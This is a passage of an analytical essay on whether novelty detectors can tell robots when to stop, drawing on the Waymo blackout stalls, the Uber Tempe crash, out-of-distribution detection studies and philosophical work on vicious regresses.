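*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) describes how stopped cars disrupted emergency services that evening. A stationary Waymo held up an ambulance, which arrived 40 minutes late. Firefighters at the substation where the outage began had to move another Waymo to make room for more crews. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times and spent two hours and 36 minutes on those calls, mostly on hold. The agency identified 42 incidents involving driverless cars, compared with six on the previous Saturday. It also admits that it often can't tell from its records which effects came from the cars and which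 from the power cut.

A human driver who had heard about the power cut would expect the next light to be dark too. Waymo has since given its cars a version of this knowledge by marking regions that have a blackout, which it says reduces the number of requests. A defender of the regress argument can point out that people supplied this context, and only after the event. The next citywide surprise was flooding. In November 2026, Campbell's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) reported that several cars caused traffic jams when they could not get through flooded streets. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) describes other unexpected situations for which the cars were not prepared. These reports suggest that blackouts were only one of many such situations, though they don't establish that a surge of requests was to blame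 again.

### One second of suppressed braking

Designers who expect too many false alarms may make the system slower to act on any alarm. Uber did this with the test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018. The woman was pushing a bicycle across a road at night, away from any crosswalk. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's final report, the car's automated system first detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The system did not identify a collision as imminent until 1.2 seconds before the impact.

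The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* says that if avoiding a collision required very hard or abrupt braking, the system held back its planned braking for one second, a delay Uber called "action suppression". During that second, the system checked the hazard and looked for another path, or the human operator took over. Uber told the investigators it had introduced the delay because it worried that false alarms could make the car perform extreme manoeuvres for no reason.

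If the car could still avoid the collision after that second, it would brake at up to 7 metres per second squared. Otherwise it would sound a warning and slow down gradually, because Uber had ruled out emergency braking that would only make a collision less severe. In Tempe, 0.2 seconds remained before impact, and the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

Braking at the limit for one second slows a car by about 16 mph, though brakes need time to reach full force. The system calculated that braking within its limits could no longer prevent the collision, but it could have made the impact less violent. The delay therefore made the late detection little better than no detection.

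According to Heavy Duty Trucking, investigators named the operator's failure to watch the road as the immediate cause of the crash, since she was looking at her phone. The driving system also failed for more than four seconds to predict the path of the woman the car hit. It classified her variously as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, and each time the class changed, it stopped using the record of her earlier movement. It treated anything classed as "unknown" as stationary and ignored it unless it was directly in the car's path. The system therefore responded less to unfamiliar objects than to familiar ones, whereas a novelty detector is meant to respond more to them.

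Uber's system looked for hazards rather than novelties, so the case is only an analogy. But its designers had the same choice as the operator in the table above. They reduced needless braking by accepting a slower response to real emergencies, and they relied on a person to compensate for the slower response. After the crash, Uber changed the system so that it would brake to reduce the severity of a collision and consider an object's earlier movement.

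### Ranking and grouping

An operator who can't check every alarm can check the most suspicious ones. This works well against chance alarms. In the bell-curve example, an operator who checks only the ten highest scores in every 100,000 steps will find the dangerous step about four times in five, with a hundredth of the work of checking every alarm.

But suppose the same 100,000 steps include 100 harmless novelties whose scores follow the same bell curve as the dangerous one. The top ten will consist almost entirely of novelties, and the dangerous one has only about a 10% chance of being among them. To do better, the operator must rank the alarms by how much they matter, which requires the sense of relevance that the detector was supposed to make unnecessary. Ranking the day's alarms also takes time. A bank can hold a suspicious payment until an analyst reviews it, but a robot rolling towards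 a police operation can't wait that long.

Grouping alarms helps when many of them have one cause. Waymo now has an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dark traffic lights, so that staff can respond to the outage as a whole. This alert is a detector that monitors the output of other detectors, and it's useful even though it doesn't understand traffic. It counts requests, and people decide what a surge means. This is consistent with the regress argument's fourth premise, which is only that a second detector also requires a choice of features. Here, somebody chose to count requests about traffic lights after such requests had caused trouble one evening.

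Grouping assumes that alarms with the same cause also need the same answer. "Treat the crossing as a four-way stop" may be right at a hundred dark crossings but wrong at one where a fire engine is approaching. Grouped alarms can also depend on one another. A commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society notes that some of the stalled taxis were blocking others, so staff might have had to move particular cars first. Remote assistance that handles each car separately may struggle to do that.

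### Slowing down instead of stopping

If the response to an alarm is cheap enough, false alarms hardly matter. Let c be the cost of responding needlessly and H the harm that a response prevents when the alarm is real. If a share q of alarms is real, responding is worthwhile when

qH > (1 − q)c.

If one alarm in a thousand is real, responding to every alarm is worthwhile when the harm prevented is at least about 1,000 times as large as the loss from a needless response. Preventing a serious injury easily meets that condition if a needless response wastes only a few seconds. If the delivery robot loses ten seconds by slowing down at each alarm, its 1,000 false alarms take up about 1% of its driving time. If it stops for two minutes each time to wait for a person, they take up 12%.

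This is the best reply because it can keep most alarms from reaching anybody. Dietterich suggests in Creighton's interview that a self-driving car might respond to an anomaly by slowing down and pulling off the road. He says that removing energy from a system is generally a good idea, but that no response is safe everywhere. If the unidentified object is a blanket of snow on an icy day, for example, the car has to consider the ice and whether the drivers behind it can brake in time.

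A mild response, such as slowing down, assumes that one action suits situations that nobody has foreseen. Slowing down gives a robot more time to avoid a child who runs into its path. It doesn't help with wet cement, which the robot still enters at a lower speed, and it makes things worse on a railway crossing. Uber's car also had a mild response, a gradual slowdown with a warning sound, which was far from enough for the emergency in Tempe.

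The cost c also has to include what other people lose. A two-minute stop at a crossing did little more to Waymo than delay a fare, but the patient who was waiting for the ambulance lost up to 40 minutes because of a stationary car. The cost also rises when many machines stop at once, since drivers can pass one stopped car but not a street full of them. The formula works only if somebody has estimated these costs for that place and time, and such estimates are least reliable in unforeseen situations.

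### Teaching the detector which alarms were false

People can also label the alarms, as the expert did in the experiments by Pimentel and colleagues, so that the detector learns to ignore harmless kinds. A few labels may be enough for a harmless novelty that keeps coming back, such as a weekly street market. The expert judges relevance case by case, without anyone having to write a rule for it.

The difficulty is again that real alarms are rare. If one alarm in a thousand is real, an expert who labels 1,000 alarms will probably see at most two dangerous cases. If the company wants to be 95% sure that fewer than one in 1,000 alarms of a certain kind is dangerous before it turns that kind off, it needs about 3,000 labelled examples, all harmless. The labels must also be right, and an expert who has dismissed thousands of alarms may not look carefully at the next one. Axelsson mentions old advice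 for burglars to beat an electronic alarm during a building's normal working hours, when the guards are used to false alarms. He also points out that an attacker can gradually teach a self-learning detector that illegitimate activity is normal.

Labeling alarms also works only if cases that look alike to the detector call for the same response. If operators correctly label hundreds of the delivery robot's rainy-day alarms as false, the detector will stop flagging wet cement as well as rain, and the robot will drive into wet cement again, as it did after the designers added a rainy trip to its baseline.

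## Do detectors miss the novelties that matter?

Detectors built on image classifiers often miss new kinds of things that resemble the known kinds, and they can miss conspicuous ones if the classifier's features don't capture the difference. The toy delivery robot missed wet cement because its designers had picked only noise and crowding as features. Most modern detectors instead take their features from a neural network, which learns features suited to some other task, such as telling cats from trucks.

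### Dogs that look like cats

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained a network that sorted small photographs into airplanes, cats and trucks with 95% accuracy. They then used its features to detect pictures of dogs, a class absent from its training. The AUROC was 0.537, barely better than guessing, because the dogs' features overlapped almost entirely with the cats'. A network can tell cats from airplanes and trucks without any feature that separates cats from dogs, and this one apparently had none.

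The detector used the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an input's features lie from the average of the nearest known class, relative to how much those features normally vary. Li and colleagues argue that such a score shows whether an input produces unusual features, not whether it comes from a different source.

Other detectors measure how uncertain the classifier is about which label to assign, but a classifier can be uncertain about a normal picture. ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, includes many that show objects from several classes. Classifiers are unusually uncertain about these, and detectors separated them from pictures of new classes with an AUROC of only about 0.6. A classifier can also be confident about something new. One that had learned only cars and trucks confidently labelled dogs as trucks.

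Detectors based on uncertainty missed more than 60% of novel pictures on average, across 14 image models and three collections of such pictures. Their thresholds were set to allow false alarms on 5% of normal pictures. Li and colleagues found the same weakness in text when they tested BART, a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. At the same false-alarm rate, the detectors missed about 95% of sentence pairs drawn from image captions and 83% to 88% of pairs adapted from questions about Wikipedia articles.

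Suppose the delivery robot's network had learned to tell pavement from road and grass. It might identify pavement by its flat, pale grey surface, which wet cement also has. A detector using that network's features would then miss the cement, even though no engineer had chosen the features badly. This supports the regress argument's second premise, that a detector cannot register a difference its features leave out, and shows that learning the features automatically doesn't remove the problem.

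### The right features for one novelty

Sometimes the network has a feature that would reveal the novelty, but hundreds of irrelevant features drown it out. Suppose a robot has 100 independent features, each with a standard deviation of 1 on normal streets, and scores a street by adding up the squared departures from their usual values. An oil slick shifts one feature by 4, and a low-hanging cable shifts a different one by 4. Normal streets score 100 on average, with a standard deviation of about 14, so the 16 points that either hazard adds are easily lost.

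| Features in the score | AUROC for the oil slick | AUROC for the cable |
|---|---|---|
| Only the one that responds to oil | 0.995 | 0.5 |
| All 100 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| All of them, if there were 1,000 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

Li and colleagues ran a real version of this comparison on four networks trained on ImageNet. They gave the Mahalanobis detector an unfair advantage by using the novel pictures themselves to choose which combinations of features to keep. The detector's AUROC rose by more than 10 percentage points on average. For two of the networks, this closed nearly all of the gap between the detector and the best result Li and colleagues thought possible with those features.

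The advantage did not carry over to other kinds of novelty. In one network, the 32 combinations chosen to reveal new object classes made the detector significantly worse at flagging unfamiliar textures and pictures from the nature site iNaturalist. This fits Janssen's theorem, under which a test that gains power in some directions has less in others.

To estimate the best possible result, Li and colleagues trained an "oracle", a simple linear classifier, on examples of both the normal and the novel pictures. Even the oracle could not fully separate them on the harder collections, and Li and colleagues call the remaining error irreducible. That is slightly too strong, because a more flexible classifier might separate them better using the same features. But the oracle is still a generous standard, since no detector in use has examples of the novelties it will meet.

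This experiment comes closest of any on detectors to testing the third premise, that nobody can fix the relevant features in advance. The best features did depend on which novelty turned up, but a fixed choice can still be useful. In the table, the robot that scores all 100 features detects both hazards better than chance, and a designer who has no idea which hazard to expect would be right to choose it over the specialist.

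### Red ink and black ink

A detector can also miss a novelty because of its colour. Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, trained networks to classify photographs of skin lesions as malignant or benign, using only photographs without ink marks. They then tested whether detectors flagged photographs with ink on the skin. When the detector used the Mahalanobis distance, the AUROC was 31.5% higher for red ink than for black, although black ought to stand out more against the reddish lesions.

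The name comes from a psychology experiment in which people watched a basketball game and counted the passes between players in white shirts. Many failed to notice a person in a black gorilla suit walking through the scene. Later research found that people are more likely to notice an unexpected object if it resembles what they are watching for.

Anthony and colleagues labelled 11,355 images by the colour of the foreign object in them and tested 40 detection methods on seven benchmarks, which also covered chest X-rays and factory products. Most methods did worse when the object's colour differed from that of the region the classifier relied on. On the real skin pictures, AUROC fell by an average of 7.1 percentage points for methods that use the network's internal features and 1.5 for methods that use its confidence. The effect varied a good deal. For a detector that measures the distance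 to the nearest training pictures, AUROC fell from about 0.86 for red ink to 0.70 for other colours, but only from 0.913 to 0.906 when the object was a colour chart.

The X-ray experiment is the best evidence that the cause is what the network has learned. The researchers trained networks to recognise enlarged hearts, which look bright on an X-ray, and then added small squares of varying brightness to the test images. The detector found bright squares more easily than dark ones. When the researchers darkened the hearts in the training images and trained new networks, the detector found dark squares more easily. The differences were moderate, about 6 and 4 points of AUROC.

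They suggest that the detectors discount colour because it varies so much among normal pictures. Suppose the standard deviation among normal lesions is 20 units for darkness and 2 for texture. A Mahalanobis detector divides each departure by the usual variation, so ink that changes the darkness by 30 adds only 1.5 standard deviations, while a mark that changes the texture by 6 adds 3. In the skin classifier, the directions that varied most among normal pictures tended to be those that distinguished ink colours. The correlation was 0.47, so this explanation is plausible but probably incomplete.

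The proposed remedy is to remove the five directions that best distinguish the two groups of colours before scoring. Anthony and colleagues found these directions using colour charts, and removing them also narrowed the gap for ink with several methods. Varying the colours at random during training was less reliable. It helped some detectors and hurt others, and a strong version lowered the classifier's accuracy by 5.5 points.

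The remedy requires somebody to know that colour is the problem and to collect examples of both groups, as a defender of the regress argument can point out. But one correction covered two different kinds of object, so the researchers did not have to treat each novelty separately.

Some of these misses would have mattered to a doctor. The classifier's accuracy fell by about 20 percentage points on pictures with purple ink and 9 on pictures with black ink, and the detector did badly on both. Across all the ink colours, though, the fall in accuracy was only weakly related to how well the detector worked.

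### An elephant with wings

Dietterich and Guyer proposed a more general explanation in 2022, the familiarity hypothesis, which is that these networks detect the absence of familiar features rather than the presence of new ones. Under this hypothesis, if a network that has never been trained on elephants gives an elephant a high novelty score, it does so because the animal's head fails to activate the features of known classes, not because the network detects the trunk and tusks.

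They tested the hypothesis on the method that flags a picture as novel when its highest class score is low. They blurred the main object in each picture to find which features responded to it, then worked out which features accounted for the scores of novel pictures. These were mainly features that normally respond to a known object and add to its class score. This may also explain why the method beat the distance-based ones in Dietterich's comparison. Each class score uses only that class's features, so the method doesn't need a single distance measure for all classes.

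A detector that relies on familiar features misses novelties that only add new ones. Dietterich gives the example of an elephant with wings, which a network trained to recognize elephants will still classify as an elephant. Similarly, a familiar street with a live cable across it still has all the features a network uses to recognize streets. A detector can also raise a false alarm when a van hides half of a familiar shopfront, because some familiar features are then missing.

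Sivaprasad and Fritz (2023), in *Don't Miss Out on Novelty*, tried to fix this by adding a separate score for new features. Their total is

A(x) = F(x) + w·G(x),

where F measures missing familiarity, G measures novelty and w balances the two. To calculate G, they use a type of network whose whole computation on a given input reduces to a single linear transformation. This gives a picture of what the network responded to. G is 1 − cos θ, where θ is the angle between that picture and the input, so it is large when much of the input played no part in the network's response. The wings would ideally increase G even though F stayed low.

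The combined score reduced misses by up to 40% on difficult tests. Its average AUROC across eight collections of images was 0.953, compared with 0.938 for the best earlier method. But Sivaprasad and Fritz had to choose which layer of the network to search for new features, so somebody still has to know roughly what sort of novelty matters. They used the raw pixels to find damage on industrial products and a late layer to find new classes similar to the known one. Even so, a specialised method did much better on the industrial products, with an AUROC of 0.991 against 0.893, although it averaged only 0.721 over all eight collections.

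Another approach checks each object in a scene separately, so that familiar objects don't prevent it from detecting an unfamiliar one nearby. *SAM3-O2D2* (2026) does this with a large pretrained model that outlines the objects it is prompted to find. An ordinary object detector first labels something as, say, a bicycle, and the method then prompts the large model to find a bicycle there. If it finds none, the object counts as novel. Some of the errors in its tests came from the object detector mislabeling a familiar object or reporting an object that wasn't there. The method also depends on the object detector to pick out the object first, and the detector is more likely to pick out a winged elephant than a patch of wet cement.

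### Training on sample outliers

Designers can also give a classifier examples of novelty. In a technique called outlier exposure, they train it to assign equal probability to every known class when the input is one of these examples. They hope it will then be uncertain about other novelties too.

Li and colleagues found that this improved the detection of most other new classes, but not of handwritten digits, which look very different from the photographs they had used as outliers. It also reduced the classifier's accuracy on changed versions of its own classes, such as noisy or blurred pictures, by more than 10%. A robot trained this way might raise more alarms at strange objects but get worse at recognising a kerb in fog.

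They also trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with an extra class for "anything else" that used cups and skyscrapers as examples. It correctly put bottles and cans in the extra class, but failed with hamsters and mice, which are closer to the known classes. Sample outliers thus share some of the weakness of a list of stop conditions, because they cover what the designer thought of and things much like it.

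Researchers usually fit a detector on some pictures from an outlier collection and test it on other pictures from the same collection. In *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty*, Lee and Kang (2026) compared this with a stricter test, in which the whole collection was left out of the fitting, to measure how much of the reported benefit remains. The table gives average AUROCs for a detector with no fitting and for one fitted to the network's full set of features.

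| Detector | ImageNet, usual test | ImageNet, strict test | CIFAR-100, usual test | CIFAR-100, strict test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No sample outliers | 0.891 | 0.891 | 0.808 | 0.808 |
| Fitted on sample outliers | 0.989 | 0.917 | 0.945 | 0.747 |

On ImageNet, about three quarters of the improvement disappeared in the strict test. On CIFAR-100, the detector with sample outliers did worse than the one without. Lee and Kang conclude that the fitted detectors had mostly learned to recognise particular collections of pictures. The gap shrank as Lee and Kang added more collections to the fitting, and it was still shrinking when they had no more to add, so a very wide range of examples might do better. Choosing a single constant on a standard validation collection did not cause this problem.

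The same difficulty arises with text. *AP-OOD* (2026), which describes a text detector, notes that sample outliers can improve the boundary between normal and novel inputs, but that designers can seldom find samples that fully represent what will turn up in use.

### Easier novelties and larger models

Detectors do much better when the novelty is large or very different from anything normal. Anthony and colleagues left out pictures in which a colour chart covered more than a tenth of the image, because detectors easily found charts that big, whatever their colour. In Sivaprasad and Fritz's comparison, the best methods have AUROCs above 0.99 on some standard collections, such as photographs of flowers. The hard cases are new classes that closely resemble known ones. Classifiers tend to mistake these new classes for the known ones with high confidence, which *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open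 Set Recognition* (2024) calls the "familiarity trap".

Larger models trained on more data also help. Dietterich expects them to have features for nearly everything people have photographed, so that a new vehicle would no longer look like a known one, even though the model had never seen it. Results from Li and colleagues partly support this. On a difficult set of new object classes, with false alarms on 5% of normal pictures, detectors based on a small network missed 83% to 86% of the novel pictures, while those based on a very large model pretrained on internet pictures missed 45% to 56%.

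That is a big improvement, but about half of the novel pictures still go undetected. Even with the large model, the oracle's AUROC was more than 5 points below perfect, and the best ordinary detector's was well below the oracle's. The researchers closed much of that gap by using the novel pictures to choose the relevant features, so irrelevant features are still a problem in large models. In a wider comparison of 54 models, the biggest improvements came from models whose pretraining had included pictures similar to the supposed novelties. Such improvements are useful in practice, but the novelties were less new to those models, so the results are little evidence of how detectors would handle truly unforeseen cases.

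A more accurate classifier isn't always a better basis for a detector. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) compared 56 differently trained versions of one network, using 21 detection methods, and found that detection improved with accuracy up to a point and then got worse. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) offers a way to choose detectors for a given network without any novel examples. It uses eight measurements of how the known classes are arranged in the network's features to predict a shortlist. The shortlists' shortfall from the best available detector was 55% to 80% smaller than that of the strongest single detector. However, the researchers judged each shortlist by its best member, and an operator without novel examples wouldn't know which member that was.

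Detectors sometimes appear to miss novelties because the test is wrong. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) reports an AUROC of 0.326 on a set of scanned documents, far worse than guessing. The test counted memos as novel, but the training data had included memos, so the detector was right to score them as normal. Removing the memos and retraining the models raised the AUROC to 0.911.

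Balachandran still thinks the wider results support Li and colleagues. In 19 correctly constructed tests, a simple classifier given labelled examples of the novelty reached AUROCs between 0.87 and 1.00, and no detector without such examples matched it. The gap was sometimes small, as with the memos. In one test on newsgroup messages it was large, with the detectors scoring between 0.51 and 0.60 and the classifier scoring 0.88. In both cases the data contained the information needed to recognise the novelty, but picking it out reliably required examples.

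Detectors can make up for some of this by examining many cases together. *Sparse, self-organizing ensembles of local kernels detect rare statistical anomalies* (Grosso, Hindupur and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that compares a batch of data with a reference batch known to be free of anomalies, and searches for small regions where the new batch has too many or too few cases. If 40 of a fleet's 10,000 trips had nearly identical readings when five would be expected from the reference batch, the method could flag the group even if each trip looked normal. It assumes that anomalies concentrate in a few small regions. The alarm also comes only after the batch is complete, so a fleet manager could use the method at the end of the day, but it would not stop a robot in front of wet cement.

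### Which misses matter?

Nearly all of these tests count any unflagged novelty as a miss, even one that called for no alarm. For example, a detector is right not to flag BART's captions if the model judges sentences from them as well as it judges other sentences. Li and colleagues make a similar point about noisy photographs and scans from a different hospital, where many users would rather have a model that can handle such images than one that raises an alarm.

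Li and colleagues also describe a collection with 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat. If dogs and cats are equally common overall, a detector that has learned the exact frequency of every breed will score any dog as 100 times less likely than any cat. A user who wants alarms about other species needs a detector that ignores breeds, while a user looking for rare breeds needs one that is sensitive to them. Li and colleagues conclude that the user ultimately defines what counts as out-of-distribution, and may still find it hard to specify the right level of detail. Anthony and colleagues say that nobody can draw an absolute boundary in advance, because doing so would presuppose a perfect detector. This claim, which comes from people who build and test detectors rather than from philosophers, is close to the regress argument.

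The evidence for the fifth premise, that such detectors flood people with alarms or miss important cases, is therefore less direct than the error rates suggest. The experiments show that detectors miss many novelties, and the ink results show that some of these misses coincide with worse decisions, but neither shows how often a robot or a software agent would carry on when it should have stopped. Most of the experiments use single still pictures and a network trained on a fixed set of classes, whereas a delivery robot also has a map, a sequence of images and a destination. Detectors do seem to handle some novelties better than others outside pictures too. *The Challenge of Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Motor Imagery BCIs* (2026), which used recordings of brain activity, found that some new classes of signal were much easier to detect than others, and that the pattern depended on the method.

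The people who missed the gorilla also complicate the argument. They had an ordinary human sense of what matters, but they overlooked something in plain view because it had no bearing on the number of passes. A robot that judged perfectly what was relevant to delivering a meal could likewise miss a hazard that made no difference to the delivery, so its designers would have to make it sensitive to more than its task.

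## Does the regress ever stop?

A regress of detectors stops if something can pick out what matters without a further judgement of what matters. People seem to do this once they know a street well, and animals have evolved mechanisms that do it. Designers can also end the regress by deciding where a robot may go. Any of these would show that the regress can end, but a robot that relied on one of them would share its limits.

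### When is a regress vicious?

An endless series is not always a problem. Every natural number has a successor, and few people think this counts against arithmetic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Infinite Regress Arguments* contrasts such harmless cases with a suspicious one, in which Anne borrows a bag of sugar from Breanna, who borrowed it from Craig, who borrowed it from Devi, and so on without end. Anne ends up with a bag of sugar although nobody has one bag fewer, so the sugar seems to have come from nowhere. If somebody in the chain had owned a bag, that would explain where the sugar came from.

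The philosopher Bob Hale's distinction between transmissive and non-transmissive explanations helps to identify the suspicious cases. Suppose we explain why one thing has a property by pointing to a second thing that has it too. Hale calls the explanation transmissive if it works only because the second thing has the property. Borrowing is transmissive, since Breanna can't lend sugar she doesn't have. An endless chain of transmissive explanations arguably doesn't explain why anything has the property in the first place. If the explanations are not transmissive, each one is complete by itself, and an endless chain of them is harmless.

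For detectors, the property is having features that suit the situation. Suppose the first detector has suitable features only because a second detector selected them. The second detector then needs features suited to selecting, so it must already have the ability it was meant to supply. A third detector would have the same need, so the regress is vicious. But suppose a microphone suits the street because loud bangs there usually mean trouble. That fact about the street holds whether or not anybody builds a second detector to check the microphone, so the company could keep adding checks forever without the first detector's success depending on them.

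Even a harmless regress can lead to more needless stops, because each added detector can raise false alarms. If the robot stops whenever any of its ten detectors raises an alarm, and each independently raises a false alarm on 1% of trips, the robot stops needlessly on 9.6% of trips.

Whether a regress is vicious also depends on what someone wants to explain. The philosopher Ricki Bliss argues that an endless chain of things, each dependent on the next, can explain why each one exists but not why anything exists at all. Similarly, an engineer can explain why the robot left shine out of its score this morning by pointing to the second detector, which registered a wet lens. But if designers don't yet know how to choose features for any detector, adding more detectors won't tell them.

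### Skills that need no further rule

The philosopher Ryle (1945) described a vicious regress of this kind in *Knowing How and Knowing That*. He argued against the view that people act intelligently only if they first consider a rule about what to do. Considering a rule is itself something people do well or badly. If doing it well required considering another rule first, nobody could ever start.

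Ryle imagined a clever chess player who tells a stupid opponent every rule and tactical maxim he can think of. The opponent memorises them all and still plays badly, because he doesn't see which maxim fits the position, or sees it and doesn't know how to apply it. A further maxim about when to use the others wouldn't help, since he would have to apply that one too. Hertzberg (2023), in *Acting Automatically*, gives a more everyday version, in which someone following an assembly manual must already know what a screwdriver is and how to use it.

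Ryle concluded that knowing how to do something is not a matter of knowing extra truths. A skilled person acts in a certain manner and doesn't also need to consult a rule mentally, just as a tidy room doesn't need an extra piece of furniture to make it tidy. By the same reasoning, a detector may stop a robot in the right places because its features, baseline and threshold suit the environment, without a component that judges relevance.

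That is a good objection to the endless regress, but it doesn't tell designers how to build such a detector. Ryle observed that people argued intelligently before Aristotle wrote down principles of logic, and that logicians extract their formulae from reasoning people can already do. Designers can likewise write down good features once people know from experience what causes trouble on pavements, but the first robot will have run into that trouble before then.

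Ludwig Wittgenstein found a similar stopping point in rule-following. The University of Houston's *Dreyfus Class Presentation* (1998) explains it with a rule for recognising plants. To apply the rule, a person has to recognise the things it mentions, such as leaves, bark and the colour green. If recognising each of these took another rule, the process would never end, so the person must eventually recognise something without a rule. In the *Philosophical Investigations*, Wittgenstein describes a shopkeeper who receives a slip marked "five red apples", then asks how the shopkeeper knows to look up the colour red. Wittgenstein replies that "explanations come to an end somewhere" (quoted in Hauptli, 2014, *Hauptli’s Lecture Supplement on Wittgenstein’s Philosophical Investigations*).

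Section 201 of the same book concerns the idea that people must interpret a rule before they can follow it. That interpretation would itself need interpreting, and Wittgenstein answers that some rule-following involves no interpretation. *The Paradox in PU § 201* describes his target as the assumption that an interpretation always comes between an expression and its use. Lane, in *Resolution in §201 of the Philosophical Investigations*, disagrees with the usual reading and argues that the section undermines itself too thoroughly to oppose any definite theory. The example of the plants doesn't depend on which reading is right.

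The Houston notes ask why people can't recognise plants without a rule if they can recognise leaves that way. This is a fair question about people, but it is less helpful to an engineer, because a light sensor can respond to brightness without a rule and still be unable to recognise a plant. A neural network can learn to recognise plants without anyone writing a rule, though someone still has to choose the training examples and what the network should learn from them.

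### Simpler parts at every level

Philosophers long mocked explanations of intelligence that put a little man, or homunculus, inside the head, because the little man's intelligence needs explaining too. In *Competition in the brain*, Dennett (2008) quotes his earlier solution, which was to replace the little man with a committee of less clever ones. A programmer who wants a computer to understand English divides the job among subsystems, then divides each of those into simpler ones. At the bottom, each part needs only enough intelligence to pick the larger of two numbers, which a machine can do. In an interview with Big Think, Dennett called this a finite regress.

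The toy detector can also be broken down into steps that don't require a sense of what matters on a street. To score the street market at (5, 7), it subtracts the coordinates of the nearest past trip, (4, 4), which leaves 1 and 3. It adds the squares of these to get 10, then takes the square root, about 3.2. This is below the threshold of 4, so the robot drives on.

However, the steps don't explain why the robot measures noise and crowding. Dennett's programmer starts with a problem that somebody has already described, and that description determines what each part does. His answer therefore shows how a detector can run without a little man inside it, but the people who set the problem still choose which features it measures.

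Dennett's regress ends because each part has an easier job than the whole. Stacking detectors works so badly partly because each new detector's job can be about as hard as the last one's. The delivery robot's second detector had to work out whether drops on the lens meant a wet street, which was about as hard as working out whether a shiny street meant wet cement. A second detector that checked only whether the microphone was still plugged in would have a much easier job, because it could read a voltage and wouldn't need a third detector to interpret it.

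In 2008 Dennett still thought his answer was basically right, but he had changed his mind about how orderly the committee is. He now believed that neurons compete for energy, raw materials and influence, whereas a computer's circuits get their power however well they perform. He suspected that people often feel a computer could never care about anything because they are dimly aware of this difference. Gesell and De Brigard (2018) argue that his revision creates a problem, because the hierarchy researchers find by dividing a person into simpler parts may not match the one they find by starting from neurons. This matters more for explaining brains than for building detectors, since engineers know what parts they have used.

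### Responding to what has mattered before

Dreyfus thought that the regress never starts for a skilled person, because experience has already changed what the person notices. A teacher in a classroom, for example, attends to chalk marks on the blackboard and ignores those on the desks. If the room gets too warm, the windows "solicit" the teacher to open them. Dreyfus says that we respond to a change only if that kind of change has mattered in the past, and then assume that everything else is the same, except for what experience suggests might also have changed.

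He found a possible mechanism in Walter Freeman's research on rabbits' sense of smell. In Freeman's model, a hungry rabbit sniffs until it finds food, and finding it strengthens some connections in the olfactory bulb, the part of the brain that first receives smells. When the rabbit next meets a similar smell, activity across the whole bulb tends towards a learned pattern, much as a ball rolls to the bottom of a bowl. The pattern depends on what the smell has meant to the rabbit, for instance that there is something to eat, rather than on the smell alone. Learning a new smell slightly alters all the other patterns. If Freeman is right, the rabbit's brain never has to go through a neutral list of facts and work out which ones matter.

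This still doesn't explain how people notice that a different situation has become relevant. Dreyfus borrowed an answer from the French philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty, who wrote that things at the edge of our vision can "summon" us to look at them. Somebody facing the front of a house, for example, already feels drawn to walk around to the back. Dreyfus suggested that situations that were relevant before stay on the horizon of our experience in the same way and can draw our attention.

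Both parts of this account depend on the past, which is a problem for anyone who wants to stop a robot in an unforeseen situation. The changes that get a response have proved significant before, and the situations that draw attention are familiar. An unprecedented danger meets neither condition. Suppose a robot has learned everything it can from 10,000 trips, none of which involved wet cement. Even if wet cement turns up on one trip in 3,300, there is about a 5% chance that 10,000 trips would include none. At that rate, a fleet that made 10,000 trips a day would meet wet cement about three times a day without having learned that it matters.

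A defender of Dreyfus could answer that experience also prepares people for new things. Somebody who has never heard a flashbang will still treat it as a reason to stay away, because other loud bangs have been dangerous. Experience does help in this way, but only when the new danger resembles an old one in the right respect. For example, wet cement may look more like safe pavement than like any known hazard in a camera image.

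People can also recognise that something is relevant when they have never considered it before, which Dreyfus found harder to explain. For example, a bettor who has never thought about goldenrod can see that it might affect a race after hearing that a horse is allergic to it. Dreyfus admitted that this ability "seems magical", since anything might be relevant to anything else, but he thought that understanding how learning changes the brain removes the mystery. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that he doesn't explain how people work out what is relevant in such cases.

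Even if Dreyfus was right about people, his account gives robot designers little help. He thought that how things matter to us depends on our needs, bodies, pleasures, pains and culture, and that a program would need a model of all this to learn to act intelligently in our world. In 2007 he saw no chance that anyone would build such a program. His requirement seems too demanding for a robot that only has to avoid wet cement, but more plausible for one that has to recognise when it is intruding on a funeral.

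### Mechanisms that fit their surroundings

In *Cognition in Context*, the philosopher Wheeler (2008) accepts much of Dreyfus's diagnosis but asks how a machine could avoid the regress. He traces the regress to the assumption that a mind starts with context-free facts and then uses context-free rules to assign relevance to them.

Wheeler's main example of a machine that avoids the regress is a robot cricket built by Barbara Webb. A female cricket finds a mate by following the male's song. Her eardrum vibrates more strongly on the side nearer the sound, so she can reach him by continually turning towards that side. Two nerve cells link her ears to her movements, and the rate at which their activity fades matches the rhythm of the male's song. Sounds with a different rhythm don't produce the right movements, so she doesn't need to classify sounds and then decide which are relevant.

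Wheeler calls such a mechanism a special-purpose adaptive coupling. It can include simple internal maps. In another of his examples, a robot heads for a light while avoiding obstacles. As it moves, it makes a temporary map of directions to avoid, uses it to choose its next movement and then makes a new one. It never calculates the shapes of the obstacles or stores their positions. Dreyfus objected that any use of internal representations brings back the question of which ones are relevant. Wheeler replied that the question doesn't arise here, because the map is useful only for avoiding obstacles.

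This convincingly ends the regress within one context. A delivery robot with a bumper switch that cuts the motor on contact doesn't need to judge whether the contact matters. But the switch implements one stop condition, and a robot with fifty such mechanisms still has a list of fifty stop conditions. Similarly, the female cricket responds to one song and doesn't look for novelty.

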